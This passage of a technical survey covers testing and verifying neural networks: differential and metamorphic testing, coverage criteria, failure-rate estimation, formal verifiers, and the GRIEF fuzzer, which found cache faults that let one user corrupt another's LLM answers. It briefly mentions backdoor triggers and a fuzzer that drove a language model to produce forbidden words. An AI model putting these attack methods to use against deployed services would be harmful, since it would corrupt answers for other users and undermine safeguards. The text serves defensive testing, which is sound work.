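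Disagreement is informative only if the altered input still has one right answer, so Pei and colleagues restricted the changes. They lightened or darkened whole pictures, or added black rectangles to imitate dirt on a lens. For Android apps, they added entries to the file that lists an app's permissions and components but never removed any, so that the app would still work. In one driving example, a network correctly turned left on a bend, but turned right into the guardrail when the picture was slightly darker.

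They tested 15 networks, three for each of five tasks, with 2,000 seeds per run. Each seed came from held-out test data.

| Task | Disagreements found for each of the three networks |
|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,073; 1,968; 827 |
| ImageNet photographs | 1,969; 1,976; 1,996 |
| Steering | 1,720; 1,866; 1,930 |
| Malicious PDF files | 1,103; 789; 1,253 |
| Malicious Android apps | 2,000; 2,000; 2,000 |

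With the best step size, the search found its first disagreement in between 0.2 and 1.1 seconds on a laptop for four of the tasks, and in 7.7 seconds for the Android apps. Nearly every ImageNet seed led to a disagreement, although the search changed only the lighting.

The method suits a tester who lacks the training data, because unlabelled proxy pictures can serve as seeds. It needs white-box access to the networks and at least one other network for the same task. A tester can download several networks that recognise common objects, but may find no other network that does the same task as a factory's private defect detector.

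### When each oracle fails

A false alarm wastes a person's time, while a missed fault stays in the product. Each substitute for a label produces both.

| Oracle | Raises a false alarm when | Misses a fault when |
|---|---|---|
| Label preservation | The change altered the true answer | The seed's label is itself wrong |
| Metamorphic relation | The relation doesn't hold for this input | Both outputs are wrong in a way that fits the relation |
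| Disagreement between models | More than one answer is acceptable | All the models make the same mistake |

A typical relation to test is that mirroring a picture should not change the network's answer. Ahuja and colleagues show a widely distributed image classifier that recognises a white shark but labels the mirrored picture "washbasin". This is an error, because the picture still shows a shark. But mirroring a "turn left" sign makes it a "turn right" sign, so a network is correct to change its answer. The tester has to decide which relations are valid for which inputs. This takes the same kind of judgement as labelling, though one decision covers many pictures.

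Relations can also be too easy to satisfy. A classifier that answered "stop" to every picture would pass every label-preservation test that only compares its outputs with each other. Testers therefore need at least a few labelled pictures to confirm that the network works at all. Ahuja and colleagues make the same point about metamorphic tests in general, noting that two conflicting outputs show that something is wrong, but both may be incorrect.

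With differential testing, the tester also has to work out which network is wrong. Pei and colleagues suggest a majority vote, but this fails when the network that disagrees is the only one that has learned the right rule.

Shared mistakes are the more serious weakness, because a search for disagreement won't report a picture on which every network gives the same wrong answer. If three networks each misread 10% of pictures independently, all three would misread the same picture only 0.1% of the time. But if 5% of pictures contain something that misleads every network, all three will misread at least 5% of pictures. Pei and colleagues expected shared mistakes to be rare because different developers build and train their networks independently, but they didn't measure how often such mistakes occur. Inputs crafted against one network often fool others, and this transfer suggests that shared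 mistakes aren't rare.

Pei and colleagues found that comparing two networks reveals faults less readily when the networks are more alike, even if they are no more accurate. They trained pairs of small digit-recognition networks on 60,000 digits each and varied how many of the digits differed within a pair. When 10,000 digits differed, the search took 257 steps on average to find an input on which the networks disagreed. When 100 differed, it took 616. When only one differed, it found no disagreement in 1,000 steps.

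An outside tester should therefore compare the target with networks that other people trained on other data. Lacking the training data is a slight advantage here, because a network the tester trains on separately labelled proxy data is less likely to make the same mistakes as the target. A surrogate trained on the target's outputs, as in the query attacks, would be a poor basis for comparison because it also learns the target's mistakes.

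### Why a failing input doesn't lead to a faulty line

The programmer in the parcel example can follow the 20 kg input through the code, line by line, to the wrong branch. The same trace is possible with a network but gives very little information, because every input of the same size goes through the same multiplications and additions. Pei and colleagues found that ten random inputs ran 100% of the code for all 15 of their networks. A failing input and a passing input differ in the numbers they produce along the way, and thousands of weights contribute to each number.

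Even the two-input network from the section on gradient searches has no single wrong number. Its score is

s(a, b) = max(0, 2a − b) − max(0, a + b − 0.6)

and it labels the input (0.38, 0.52) as B when the right answer is A. Three different edits correct this. The last column gives the score for another input, (0.70, 0.67), which should be B.

| Edit | Score at (0.38, 0.52) | Score at (0.70, 0.67) |
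|---|---|---|
| None | −0.06 | −0.04 |
| Raise the constant from 0.6 to 0.67 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Raise the weight on a from 2 to 2.2 in the first unit | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Cut the weight on b from 1 to 0.85 in the first unit | 0.02 | 0.06 |

A positive score means A, so each edit corrects the output for the failing input but makes the output for the other input wrong. The failing input doesn't show which edit is best or whether any of the edited weights caused the error, and a real network has millions of weights that could be edited.

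A failing input also usually has others near it. Around the seed (0.50, 0.40), with a budget of 0.12, the network gives the wrong label throughout a triangle that fills 1/64 of the permitted square. A search run a thousand times may report a thousand failures from this triangle, all with the same cause. Pei and colleagues warn that a tester can produce any number of disagreements with one root cause by making tiny changes to the first, so the number found is a poor measure of how good the tests are.

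Of the 6,339 erroneous behaviours that DeepTest reported, 4,112 came from a single network, Rambo, in artificial fog. Fog caused only 201 in Chauffeur and 135 in Epoch. Rambo's 4,112 errors may all come from one weakness to this kind of fog. Software testers face a similar problem when a fuzzer (a tool that feeds a program large numbers of generated inputs) reports thousands of crashes. They group the crashes by where in the code each one happened. Nobody has an equally reliable way to group a network's failures by cause.

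### Repair and its side effects

*PRUNE* (2025) divides repair methods into retraining, changing particular weights, and patching, which adds something to the network. All three aim to correct the network's answers on a set of failing inputs while keeping its performance on everything else. A tester can check the corrections with the failing inputs and their labels. Checking performance on everything else requires a good sample of other inputs, which a tester without the training data lacks.

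Retraining on the failing inputs alone is risky. Suppose a developer trains a network further on 100 altered stop signs that it misreads. All 100 are labeled "stop", so the network can lower its loss by answering "stop" more readily to any sign. Mixing in ordinary examples of all the classes prevents this, and developers normally take these examples from the original training data.

Tian and colleagues retrained the driving model Epoch on the original data and two thirds of their foggy and rainy pictures, then tested it on the remaining third. Its mean squared error fell from 0.18 to 0.10 in fog and from 0.13 to 0.07 in rain. The main risk was that retraining would make ordinary driving worse, but the error on unaltered pictures also fell, from 0.10 to 0.09. The test used the same artificial rain and fog as the retraining, so it can't show whether Epoch improved in real weather.

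Pei and colleagues added 100 of their generated inputs, labeled by majority vote, to the 60,000 original digits. After five more rounds of training, average accuracy rose by 1 to 3 percentage points more than with the same number of random or crafted inputs. This retraining also required the original data.

*NNrepair* (2021) instead edits the network's weights. It looks for the weights most likely to be responsible for errors, then uses a constraint solver, a program that finds numbers satisfying a list of conditions, to calculate new values. It makes several repaired "experts", each more accurate on a particular label, and combines their answers. On digits and CIFAR-10 pictures, the repairs raised accuracy by up to 45.56 percentage points on poisoned data and 10.40 on crafted inputs. Overall accuracy rose by 0.20 points. The method requires no retraining or new data, but a developer could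 still reuse the training data, so it is unclear whether outsiders without that data could use the method.

DeepInspect repaired backdoors without the training data. It retrained the network on images recovered from the network itself, which cut the triggers' success rate to 10% or less, usually with little effect on accuracy. But a backdoor is unusually easy to repair, because one pattern causes all the failures and the network should simply ignore it. A network that confuses two kinds of road sign in poor light has no comparable pattern to remove.

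After a repair, the tester has to repeat the search, on new seeds as well as the old ones, rather than just rerun the saved failing inputs. The retrained network may classify those exact pictures correctly and still fail on very similar ones, as networks trained against the one-step gradient attack did under stronger attacks. Retraining can also change every weight, so the results of tests the network passed earlier no longer apply. In the parcel program, by contrast, a programmer can see that a corrected price rule doesn't affect the address labels.

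### Where ordinary testing still applies

Ordinary software prepares a network's inputs and trains it, and a programmer can locate and correct a fault in that code. Ahuja and colleagues cite an earlier study in which metamorphic relations caught an average of 71% of the implementation bugs in image classifiers, a rate they consider too low for safety-critical use.

The software that serves large language models is especially complicated. It processes many people's requests in batches and stores intermediate results in a KV cache, so that requests with the same opening text can reuse them. A mistake in this process can mix up unrelated requests. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing*, looked for such mistakes in vLLM and SGLang, two widely used open-source serving programs. Their tool, GRIEF, needs no training data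 and tests the server rather than the model.

GRIEF is a fuzzer, but its test input is a timed schedule of requests from several users:

1. Write a schedule that sets when each user sends, cancels or drops a request.
2. Run it on a live server, and record response times, memory use, outputs and events in the cache.
3. Keep schedules that put the server under strain. Alter them by shifting times, adding or deleting events, or joining parts of two schedules.
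4. Replay any suspicious schedule under controlled conditions to see whether the problem recurs.

The check on outputs is a metamorphic relation: the same prompt should get the same answer regardless of who else is using the server. Harmless rounding differences can break this relation when two next words are almost equally likely. GRIEF therefore finds the first token at which the original output and the clean replay differ, and computes

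Δ = L(replayed token) − L(original token)

where L is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives each token in the clean replay. If the original token is among the likeliest and Δ is small, GRIEF dismisses the case. Suppose the original answer was 63 and the replay gives 87. With log-probabilities of −0.70 for 87 and −0.72 for 63, Δ is 0.02 and the difference means nothing. With −0.01 and −7, Δ is 6.99, and the model would hardly ever have produced 63 on its own.

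Zhao and colleagues ran GRIEF for eight hours on each program, using a small language model. In the May 2026 version of their paper, they reported 15 potential vulnerabilities, 10 of which developers had confirmed, though their breakdown by type adds up to only 13. Two had received CVE identifiers, the standard catalogue numbers for publicly known security flaws, and further requests were pending. Brachfeld (2026), writing for the University of Maryland, reported that by July the totals were 16 vulnerabilities, 10 confirmed and four CVE identifiers. The study was still under review at that point.

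All seven cache and isolation faults in the May breakdown were confirmed. For one of them, the researchers asked a larger model, Qwen3-8B, school arithmetic questions while another user sent requests that triggered the bug. One question involved adding 24 baby outfits from a friend, twice as many from a party and 15 from a grandmother. With no other user on the server, the model answered 87 in all ten trials. During the attack, it left out the first 24 and answered 63 in all ten, in fluent and confident prose. When an ordinary user replaced the attacker, the answers stayed stable.

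Other faults cut off service. In vLLM, one client that sent a single permitted type of request, one at a time, raised the median wait for other users' first word from 12 milliseconds to 19 seconds. Only 16 of the other users' requests received any output during the 47 minutes of interference. The server reported no errors and recovered when the client stopped. In SGLang, GRIEF took about two minutes to find a schedule of 53 events that crashed the server, although the server accepted each kind of request on its own. Replaying the schedule crashed a fresh server in about ten seconds, which gave the developers a reliable way to reproduce the fault.

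The case studies in the May paper don't demonstrate Brachfeld's claim that one user's private prompt appeared in another user's session. When the researchers replaced the attacker's text with unrelated text, the corrupted answers stayed exactly the same, so the attacker's words were not leaking into the victim's answer, at least for that bug.

These faults matter to someone testing the model through queries because a corrupted answer looks just like a mistake by the network, and Brachfeld reports that users often take it for one. A tester who gets a surprising wrong answer from a busy service should send the same query again, preferably on a quiet server, before attributing the error to the weights. The tests in the earlier sections can't find these faults if they run on a private copy of the model with only one user.

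### A new discipline or an old one

Pei et al. and Tian et al. argue that neural networks need their own testing methods. Ordinary test tools are designed for logic that a programmer wrote as branches, and they measure progress by how much of the code has run. A network's logic is in its weights, so a test can run every line of code and reveal almost nothing. Tian et al. add that the solvers that generate inputs for ordinary programs have trouble with the nonlinear arithmetic of networks.

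The opposing view is that security and software testers already had the main ideas. Fuzzers generate many inputs and keep the promising ones for further changes, much as Square Attack keeps a square-shaped change that helps the attack. Property-based testing checks a general rule on many generated inputs, for example that reversing a list twice gives back the original. "No change within ε alters the answer" is a rule of the same form. Penetration testers, hired by an organisation to break into its systems, study a particular defence and design an attack for it, as Athalye, Carlini and Wagner did for defences that mask gradients. The terms "metamorphic testing" and "differential testing" were both in use by 1998.

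Ahuja and colleagues argue that established software testing methods apply to neural networks, but that testers have to adapt them. The evidence mostly supports this view for making inputs and judging outputs. DeepTest and DeepXplore combined older oracles with new measurements, and GRIEF applied a metamorphic relation to ordinary code and found bugs that developers confirmed.

The case for a new discipline is stronger for what happens after a failure than for the search, since a tester can't point the developer to a faulty line or be sure that a repair is safe. But the search also differs somewhat. Pei and colleagues describe a program with a bug that appears for just one input value, the hexadecimal number deadbeef. A random test would hit it about once in 4.3 billion tries, and a tester who tried a nearby value couldn't tell that it was close. Most network failures are easier to find because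 the scores change gradually and a tester can follow the gradient, though a well-hidden backdoor is more like the deadbeef bug.

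## How much testing is enough: coverage, failure rates and proofs

Testers of ordinary software often stop when their tests have run enough of the code. *DeepGauge* (Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2018) mentions a European space standard that requires tests to run every statement in software at two critical levels. This rule doesn't work for neural networks, because ten random inputs ran all the code of every network that Pei and colleagues tested. Researchers have instead proposed measuring how much of a network's internal behaviour the tests exercise, estimating how often the network fails, or proving that no failing input exists within a budget.

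### Neuron coverage

Pei and colleagues introduced neuron coverage together with DeepXplore, their search for disagreements between networks. A neuron is one of the network's internal units, and a test covers it by pushing its output above a threshold t:

coverage(T) = |{ n : φ(x, n) > t for some x in T }| / |N|

Here T is the set of tests, N is the set of neurons and φ(x, n) is the output of neuron n for input x.

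The two-input network from earlier sections shows the weakness of this measure. With t = 0, the single input (0.50, 0.40) switches on both units, so coverage is 100% after one passing test. The failing input (0.38, 0.52) switches on the same two units, so testing it does not increase coverage.

In larger networks, neuron coverage depends on the threshold and the network's design. Pei and colleagues ran 10,000 handwritten digits through three networks and covered 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons. But *TensorFuzz* (Odena and Goodfellow, 2018) cites an experiment in which 25 random digits covered nearly all of a digit classifier's neurons, so high coverage there required almost no testing.

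### DeepGauge's finer criteria

Ma and colleagues wanted to measure how strongly each neuron responds, not just whether it switches on. They ran the training data through the network, recorded each neuron's lowest and highest output, and then defined five criteria.

| Criterion | What it measures | Needs the training data |
|---|---|---|
| k-multisection coverage | Share of k equal sections of each neuron's range that the tests reach | Yes |
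| Boundary coverage | Share of the regions below and above the neurons' ranges that the tests reach | Yes |
| Strong activation coverage | Share of neurons that some test pushes above their range | Yes |
| Top-k coverage | Share of neurons that are among the k most active in their layer for some test | No |
| Top-k patterns | Number of different combinations of most active neurons across the layers | No |

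Suppose a neuron's output ranged from 0 to 1 on the training data, and that range is divided into k = 10 equal sections. Tests that produce outputs of 0.05, 0.32, 0.38 and 1.20 reach two of the ten sections, so multisection coverage is 20%. The output of 1.20 reaches the region above the range.

A tester without the training data can't find these ranges. Proxy data would give substitute ranges, but an output outside them might only mean that the input differs from the proxy data.

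Surprise adequacy depends on the training data even more. Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, argue that a good test should differ from the training data, but not too much. The survey *Machine Learning Testing* (2019) describes two ways to measure this difference. One estimates how likely it is that the training data included a similar input. The other compares the neurons' outputs for the new input with their outputs for the training examples. In the usual version of the second method, the tester finds the nearest training example of the predicted class, then divides the distance between the input and that example by the distance between that example and the nearest one of any other class. If the distances are 3 and 6, the surprise is 0.5. The calculation needs the individual training examples, not just each neuron's range.

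Ma and colleagues added 10,000 crafted digits to 10,000 ordinary ones to see whether their criteria respond to failures. The table shows the results for one small network and two attacks. One of the attacks, JSMA, changes a few pixels by a large amount.

| Criterion | Ordinary digits | With JSMA digits | With Carlini-Wagner digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multisection, k = 10,000 (%) | 39.7 | 52.3 | 50.1 |
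| Boundary (%) | 9.1 | 16.2 | 10.5 |
| Strong activation (%) | 13.5 | 27.7 | 13.5 |
| Top-1 coverage (%) | 62.2 | 66.2 | 64.9 |
| Top-1 patterns | 787 | 1,395 | 1,389 |

Ma and colleagues conclude that higher coverage may mean a better chance of finding defects. But the larger sets contained twice as many digits, and the experiment didn't compare them with sets enlarged by 10,000 ordinary digits. Strong activation coverage also didn't rise with the Carlini-Wagner inputs, although the researchers call that attack arguably the most effective of the four they used. On large networks, counting patterns can be almost the same as counting inputs. On ResNet-50, 5,000 ordinary photographs produced 4,999 patterns.

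### TensorFuzz

Odena and Goodfellow avoided fixed ranges by comparing each test with earlier tests. Their program, TensorFuzz, adapts the coverage-guided fuzzers of ordinary software:

1. Start with a collection of at least one valid input.
2. Pick an input from the collection, favouring recent additions.
3. Change it at random. For a picture, add noise, with a limit on the total change if the right answer must stay the same. For text, add, delete or replace a character.
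4. Run the network and record some internal outputs, often just the logits or the layer before them.
5. If the network has reached the state that the tester is looking for, such as a numerical error, save the input as a failure.
6. Find the most similar record from earlier inputs. If the Euclidean distance to it exceeds a chosen limit, add the new input to the collection.
7. Return to step 2.

The probability of picking an input added at time tₖ is proportional to e^(tₖ). If the collection contains inputs added at times 1, 2 and 3, their probabilities are 9%, 24% and 67%.

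TensorFuzz works well for faults that gradients can't help locate. Odena and Goodfellow trained a digit classifier with a deliberately unsafe calculation that could produce "not a number", the computer's result for an invalid operation. No digit in the dataset triggered the error. All ten TensorFuzz runs found an input that did, while ten random searches of 100,000 samples each found none.

TensorFuzz also compared a digit classifier with a copy that stored its numbers in 16 bits instead of 32. The two versions agreed on all 10,000 test digits. With changes of up to 0.4 per pixel, TensorFuzz found disagreements for about 70% of the digits it tried, while random search with the same number of changes found none. In a third test, TensorFuzz made a small language model produce six of ten forbidden words in 24 hours, compared with one for random search.

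The method needs ordinary inputs to start from, but no training data. It provides no stopping point for testing, because the number of states it counts as new depends on the distance limit the tester has chosen.

### Evidence against coverage as a goal

If coverage measures the quality of a test set, raising it should expose more failures. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is neuron coverage a meaningful measure for testing deep neural networks?*, tested this directly. They added a term to existing attacks that rewards a wider variety of neuron outputs, so that the same attack could produce test sets with different levels of coverage. They used digits and CIFAR-10 photographs and compared the sets in three ways:

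- how many failures they exposed
- how natural the inputs looked
- how evenly the network's answers were spread over the classes

The last comparison uses Pielou's evenness, a measure from ecology that is 1 if the answers are spread evenly across all classes and 0 if every answer is the same. If half the answers in a ten-class problem are "cat" and half are "dog", the evenness is ln 2 / ln 10 = 0.30.

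Harel-Canada and colleagues found that test sets with higher neuron coverage exposed fewer failures, contained less natural inputs and produced more lopsided answers. They therefore doubt that testers should try to increase neuron coverage at all. Their result concerns coverage as a goal for crafted inputs, so it doesn't rule out using low coverage as a warning that a test set lacks variety.

Other studies support this. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that earlier tools found faults because they searched for crafted inputs, not because they raised coverage. According to *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), Yan and colleagues retrained networks on inputs from a coverage-guided tool and found that the networks' quality didn't rise with coverage. The tool was also less effective than projected gradient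 descent.

Supporters of coverage have mostly responded by changing the measure. Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021) accept that the neuron criteria correlate only weakly with the quality of a test set. They propose looking at the distribution of a whole layer's outputs, because neurons work together and counting them separately misses this. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) critically review this criterion in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*. No coverage percentage yet has a known relation to the number of failures that remain.

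### Estimating a failure rate

Random sampling gives a figure with a clear meaning. Suppose a network fails on a share p of the inputs from some source. The chance that it passes n independent random tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. If all n tests pass, a tester can be 95% confident that p is below the value that solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or approximately p = 3/n

After 3,000 tests with no failures, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is 0.1%. One failure in 3,000 tests would raise it to about 0.16%. Showing with the same confidence that fewer than one input in a million fails would take about three million tests with no failures.

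The result applies only to inputs from the same source as the sample. If the 3,000 photographs show road signs on dry days, the limit doesn't apply to signs in snow. The tests also have to be independent, so noisy copies of the same few signs don't count as separate tests.

The limit also doesn't apply to crafted inputs, because an attacker doesn't choose inputs at random. In the linear example with 10,000 inputs, random changes of 0.01 caused a failure about once in 3.5 million tries. 3,000 such tests would find no failures 99.9% of the time, and the tester could correctly report a failure rate below 0.1%. Yet a crafted change one twentieth as large would still make the model fail.

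### Sampling rare failures

In 2018 Stefan Webb and colleagues showed how to estimate very small failure rates without millions of random tests for each failure. They adapted multilevel splitting, a technique for simulating rare events, which approaches the failures in stages:

1. Draw 1,000 random inputs, for example by adding noise to a seed within the budget.
2. For each one, subtract the right class's logit from the highest wrong one. The result is negative for a correct answer and rises towards zero as the input approaches a failure.
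3. Keep the 100 inputs closest to failure, and note the lowest result among them as the new minimum.
4. Copy these inputs until there are 1,000 again. Move each copy by many small random steps, rejecting any step that takes it below the minimum.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until a large share of the inputs fail, then multiply the shares from all the stages.

If six stages each keep a tenth of the inputs and 29% of the final set fail, the estimated rate is 0.1⁶ × 0.29, or about one in 3.5 million. With 100 steps per copy, this estimate takes about 600,000 queries. Ordinary sampling would need about 3.5 million queries on average to find one failure, and far more to estimate the rate well.

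The method needs the network's scores but not its training data. It also produces failing inputs, so it can reveal faults that a few thousand random tests would miss. However, the copies can all gather in one region and miss a small pocket of failures elsewhere, so an estimate of zero does not prove that the network has no failures.

### Proving safety with intervals

A verifier is a program that tries to prove a statement about every input within the budget, instead of testing some of them. The simplest method calculates the lowest and highest values each unit can take.

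The two-input network's score is

s(a, b) = max(0, 2a − b) − max(0, a + b − 0.6)

and a positive score means class A. With the seed (0.50, 0.40) and a budget of 0.05, a lies between 0.45 and 0.55 and b between 0.35 and 0.45. The first unit is smallest when a is low and b is high, which gives 2 × 0.45 − 0.45 = 0.45. The second is largest when both are high, which gives 0.55 + 0.45 − 0.6 = 0.40. The score can't be lower than 0.45 − 0.40 = 0.05, so every input within the budget belongs to class A.

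| Budget | First unit | Second unit | Proven lower limit of the score | True lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.45 to 0.75 | 0.20 to 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 0.08 | 0.36 to 0.84 | 0.14 to 0.46 | −0.10 | 0.06 |

With a budget of 0.08, the limit is negative, so the method proves nothing, although no failing input exists. The calculation combines the first unit's lowest value, which occurs at a = 0.42, with the second unit's highest value, which occurs at a = 0.58, and no single input produces both. For small budgets, the interval limit is 0.3 − 5ε, while the true minimum is 0.3 − 3ε. Intervals can therefore prove safety only for budgets below 0.06, although the class is safe for any budget below 0.1.

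This slack grows from layer to layer. For a deep network with ordinary training, the intervals usually become too wide to prove anything useful. Developers can train a network to keep its intervals narrow, but an outside tester has to test the network as it is.

### How α,β-CROWN tightens the limits

α,β-CROWN is an open-source verifier that keeps track of how each unit depends on the inputs. At a budget of 0.08, both units of the example are always on, so the score is exactly a − 2b + 0.6. Its lowest value is 0.42 − 0.96 + 0.6 = 0.06, and the proof succeeds.

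Units that may be on or off are harder. For the seed (0.30, 0.20) with a budget of 0.12, the first unit is always on, and its lowest value is 0.04. The quantity inside the second unit, z = a + b − 0.6, ranges from −0.34 to 0.14, so that unit can be on or off. Intervals give a lower limit of 0.04 − 0.14 = −0.10.

CROWN, the method at the core of the verifier, replaces the bent function max(0, z) with a straight line that lies on or above it throughout the range:

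max(0, z) ≤ 0.14 · (z + 0.34) / 0.48

Substituting this line gives a score of at least 1.708a − 1.292b + 0.076, which is lowest at a = 0.18, b = 0.32. The new limit of −0.03 is better than −0.10 but still does not give a proof.

The verifier then splits the problem into two cases, a technique called branch and bound. If the second unit is off, the score is 2a − b, which is at least 0.04. If it is on, the score is a − 2b + 0.6, which is at least 0.14. The score is positive in both cases, so the network gives class A for every input within the budget.

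The program adjusts the numbers α and β to improve its limits. For units that raise the score, the verifier needs a line that stays at or below max(0, z). Any line αz with α between 0 and 1 works, and the program searches for the best slopes by gradient ascent. β adds the condition that defines each case to the calculation. In the case where the second unit is on, a + b must be at least 0.6, but the limit of 0.14 came from a point where a + b is only 0.5. Subtracting β(a + b − 0.6) from the score can't raise it anywhere in this case, so the result is still a valid lower limit. With β = 1, the limit rises from 0.14 to 0.24, which is the true minimum for this case.

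Tighter bounds matter because the number of cases can double each time the verifier splits a unit. α,β-CROWN processes many cases at once on a graphics processor, but it still runs out of time on difficult problems.

### The 2026 verification competition

An annual competition compares verifiers on the same problems and on hardware of equal cost. Eight teams took part in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*) and eleven in 2026 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). A typical problem consists of a network, one image and a budget for how much the image may change. The verifier must either prove that no change within the budget alters the network's answer or produce a counterexample, which is an altered image that does.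 Verifiers gain 10 points for a correct result and lose 150 for an incorrect one.

The main track had 3,373 problems. The table lists the four best tools and SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry that runs projected gradient descent and then CROWN without splitting.

| Tool | Proofs | Counterexamples | Total settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,182 | 3,164 |
| Vibecheck | 1,947 | 1,161 | 3,108 |
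| PyRAT | 1,586 | 1,093 | 2,679 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 998 | 2,637 |
| SuperSimple | 544 | 1,007 | 1,551 |

SuperSimple found most of the counterexamples but only about a quarter as many proofs as the winner. A tester looking for failures can therefore find many with a simple attack. The exception was a set of 60 problems that the organisers included to test the verifiers themselves, some with counterexamples that gradient attacks have trouble finding. α,β-CROWN found 45 counterexamples in this set, and SuperSimple found none.

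Vibecheck came second although its two developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool.

The networks ranged from a few hundred weights to 138 million. The next table shows how α,β-CROWN did on some of them.

| Task | Weights | Proved | Counterexamples | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Aircraft collision warnings | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
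| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Road signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet photographs | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Size alone is a poor guide to difficulty. Some of the VGG-16 problems allow a change to only one pixel. The transformer problems allow changes of only 1/255 per pixel value, but their designers had removed the easy ones. No tool proved any of the road sign problems. The sentence classifier works on 30 numbers that represent a sentence, so a counterexample may not match any sentence a person could write.

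Verifiers can also make mistakes. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, far more than any other entry. Nobody produced a counterexample, but the problems' designers had removed the pictures with known counterexamples, so a false proof would be hard to detect. On other problems, ACT gave ten incorrect or unsupported answers. Ladner and colleagues want future tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

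Even a correct proof may describe an idealised network. Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results, so the network's answer can differ from the proven one for inputs very close to a decision boundary. Odena and Goodfellow gave the same reason for testing the software as it runs.

### Proofs as a lower limit on robust accuracy

Proofs add a lower limit on robust accuracy to the upper limit that attacks give. For a CIFAR-10 network trained to be easy to verify, Ladner and colleagues report that the verifier α,β-CROWN proved 60.28% of 10,000 test pictures safe with a perturbation budget of 2/255. It ran out of time on another 14.33% after 1,000 seconds each, so the true robust accuracy is between 60.28% and 74.61%.

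Networks that are easy to verify tend to be less accurate. A similar network classified 57.19% of unaltered pictures correctly, and the verifier proved 35.49% safe against pixel changes of up to 8/255. The leading network on RobustBench classifies 93.68% of unaltered pictures correctly, so choosing the provable network would lower ordinary accuracy by about 36 percentage points.

### Certificates from queries

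Verifiers like α,β-CROWN need the weights. Randomised smoothing, which Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter put on a firm footing in 2019, needs only labels:

1. Make many copies of the seed and add fresh random noise with standard deviation σ to each.
2. Ask the network to label every copy, and take the most common label as the answer.
3. Calculate a lower limit, p, on the probability that a noisy copy gets this label, at a chosen confidence such as 99.9%.
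4. If p is above one half, certify that the majority answer stays the same for any change of Euclidean size less than R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. If σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, then R = σΦ⁻¹(p) = 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. The method works because a small change to the seed moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly. The old and new clouds mostly overlap, so the vote can't change much.

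A radius of 0.64 is modest for a large photograph. Across its 150,528 numbers, that radius covers a change of only about 0.0017 to every number, less than half of one step on the 0–255 scale. The radius also grows slowly with more queries. If all 100,000 copies get the same label, the radius certified at 99.9% confidence is about 3.8σ.

The guarantee applies only to the majority vote, so a product that runs the original network once on each picture doesn't get it. Ordinary networks also tend to misread noisy pictures, so developers usually train them on noisy pictures first. A tester who can't retrain the network can put a noise-removing network in front of it, but somebody has to train the noise-removing network on real pictures.

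### CLEVER and the objection to it

In 2018 Tsui-Wei Weng and colleagues proposed CLEVER, a score that estimates how far an input is from the nearest failure. Like GREAT Score, it summarises robustness without running an attack, but it uses the gradients around a particular seed. It divides the right class's lead over another class by the steepest rate at which that lead can fall:

safe distance ≥ (Z_c − Z_j) / L

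Z_c and Z_j are the logits of the right class and another class, and L is the largest gradient of the lead, Z_c − Z_j, near the seed. The tester repeats this for each wrong class and takes the smallest distance. In the two-input example, the lead at (0.50, 0.40) is 0.3 and its gradient is (1, −2). If each input may change by up to the same amount, the lead can fall by 3 per unit of change, so the safe distance is 0.3/3 = 0.1. Measured by Euclidean distance, it is 0.3/√5 = 0.134. Both match the exact results from earlier.

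Nobody can measure a large network's gradient at every point around a seed, so CLEVER measures it at random points and records the largest gradient in each batch. It then estimates L from these maximums using extreme value theory, which engineers also use to predict rare floods from yearly maximums. The formula is a proof only when L is a true upper limit on the gradient. If the sample misses a small steep region, the estimated L is too low and the score overstates the network's safety.

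Ian Goodfellow objected in 2018 that gradient masking can make the CLEVER score badly wrong. In the earlier example with rounded inputs, the gradient is zero almost everywhere, so CLEVER would divide 0.3 by zero and give an infinite safe distance, although failing inputs still exist.

Weng and colleagues replied with an extension that uses backward pass differentiable approximation, which ignores a step such as rounding when computing the gradient. In the example, this restores the gradient (1, −2) and a distance of about 0.1. The extension handles masking that the tester has noticed and can work around. The result is still an estimate rather than a proof, and a tester who overlooked the masking would still get a reassuring number.

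### One seed and one kind of change

A proof for one photograph of a stop sign covers only that photograph and changes to it within the budget, not another stop sign or the same sign turned by five degrees. Researchers can try to prove that a network handles other kinds of change, but the range they can prove may be tiny. In one set of competition problems, a camera moves by as little as a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by 0.00025 degrees. The best tools proved 93 of those 100 problems.

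Networks with very few inputs are an exception. The 2026 competition included control networks with two to six inputs, and the verifier had to check every state within set bounds. The best tools proved six of the 12 cases and found counterexamples for the rest. Nobody can do this for photographs, because nobody can define the set of all possible pictures of a stop sign.

A tester can still combine proofs with sampling. If a verifier proves 3,000 randomly chosen road-sign photographs safe, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of photographs from the same source have a failing input within the budget. Unlike the earlier limit on random failures, this one covers crafted changes, but only the kind that the verifier checked. The tester needs 3,000 representative photographs, which someone without the training data may find harder to get than the proofs.
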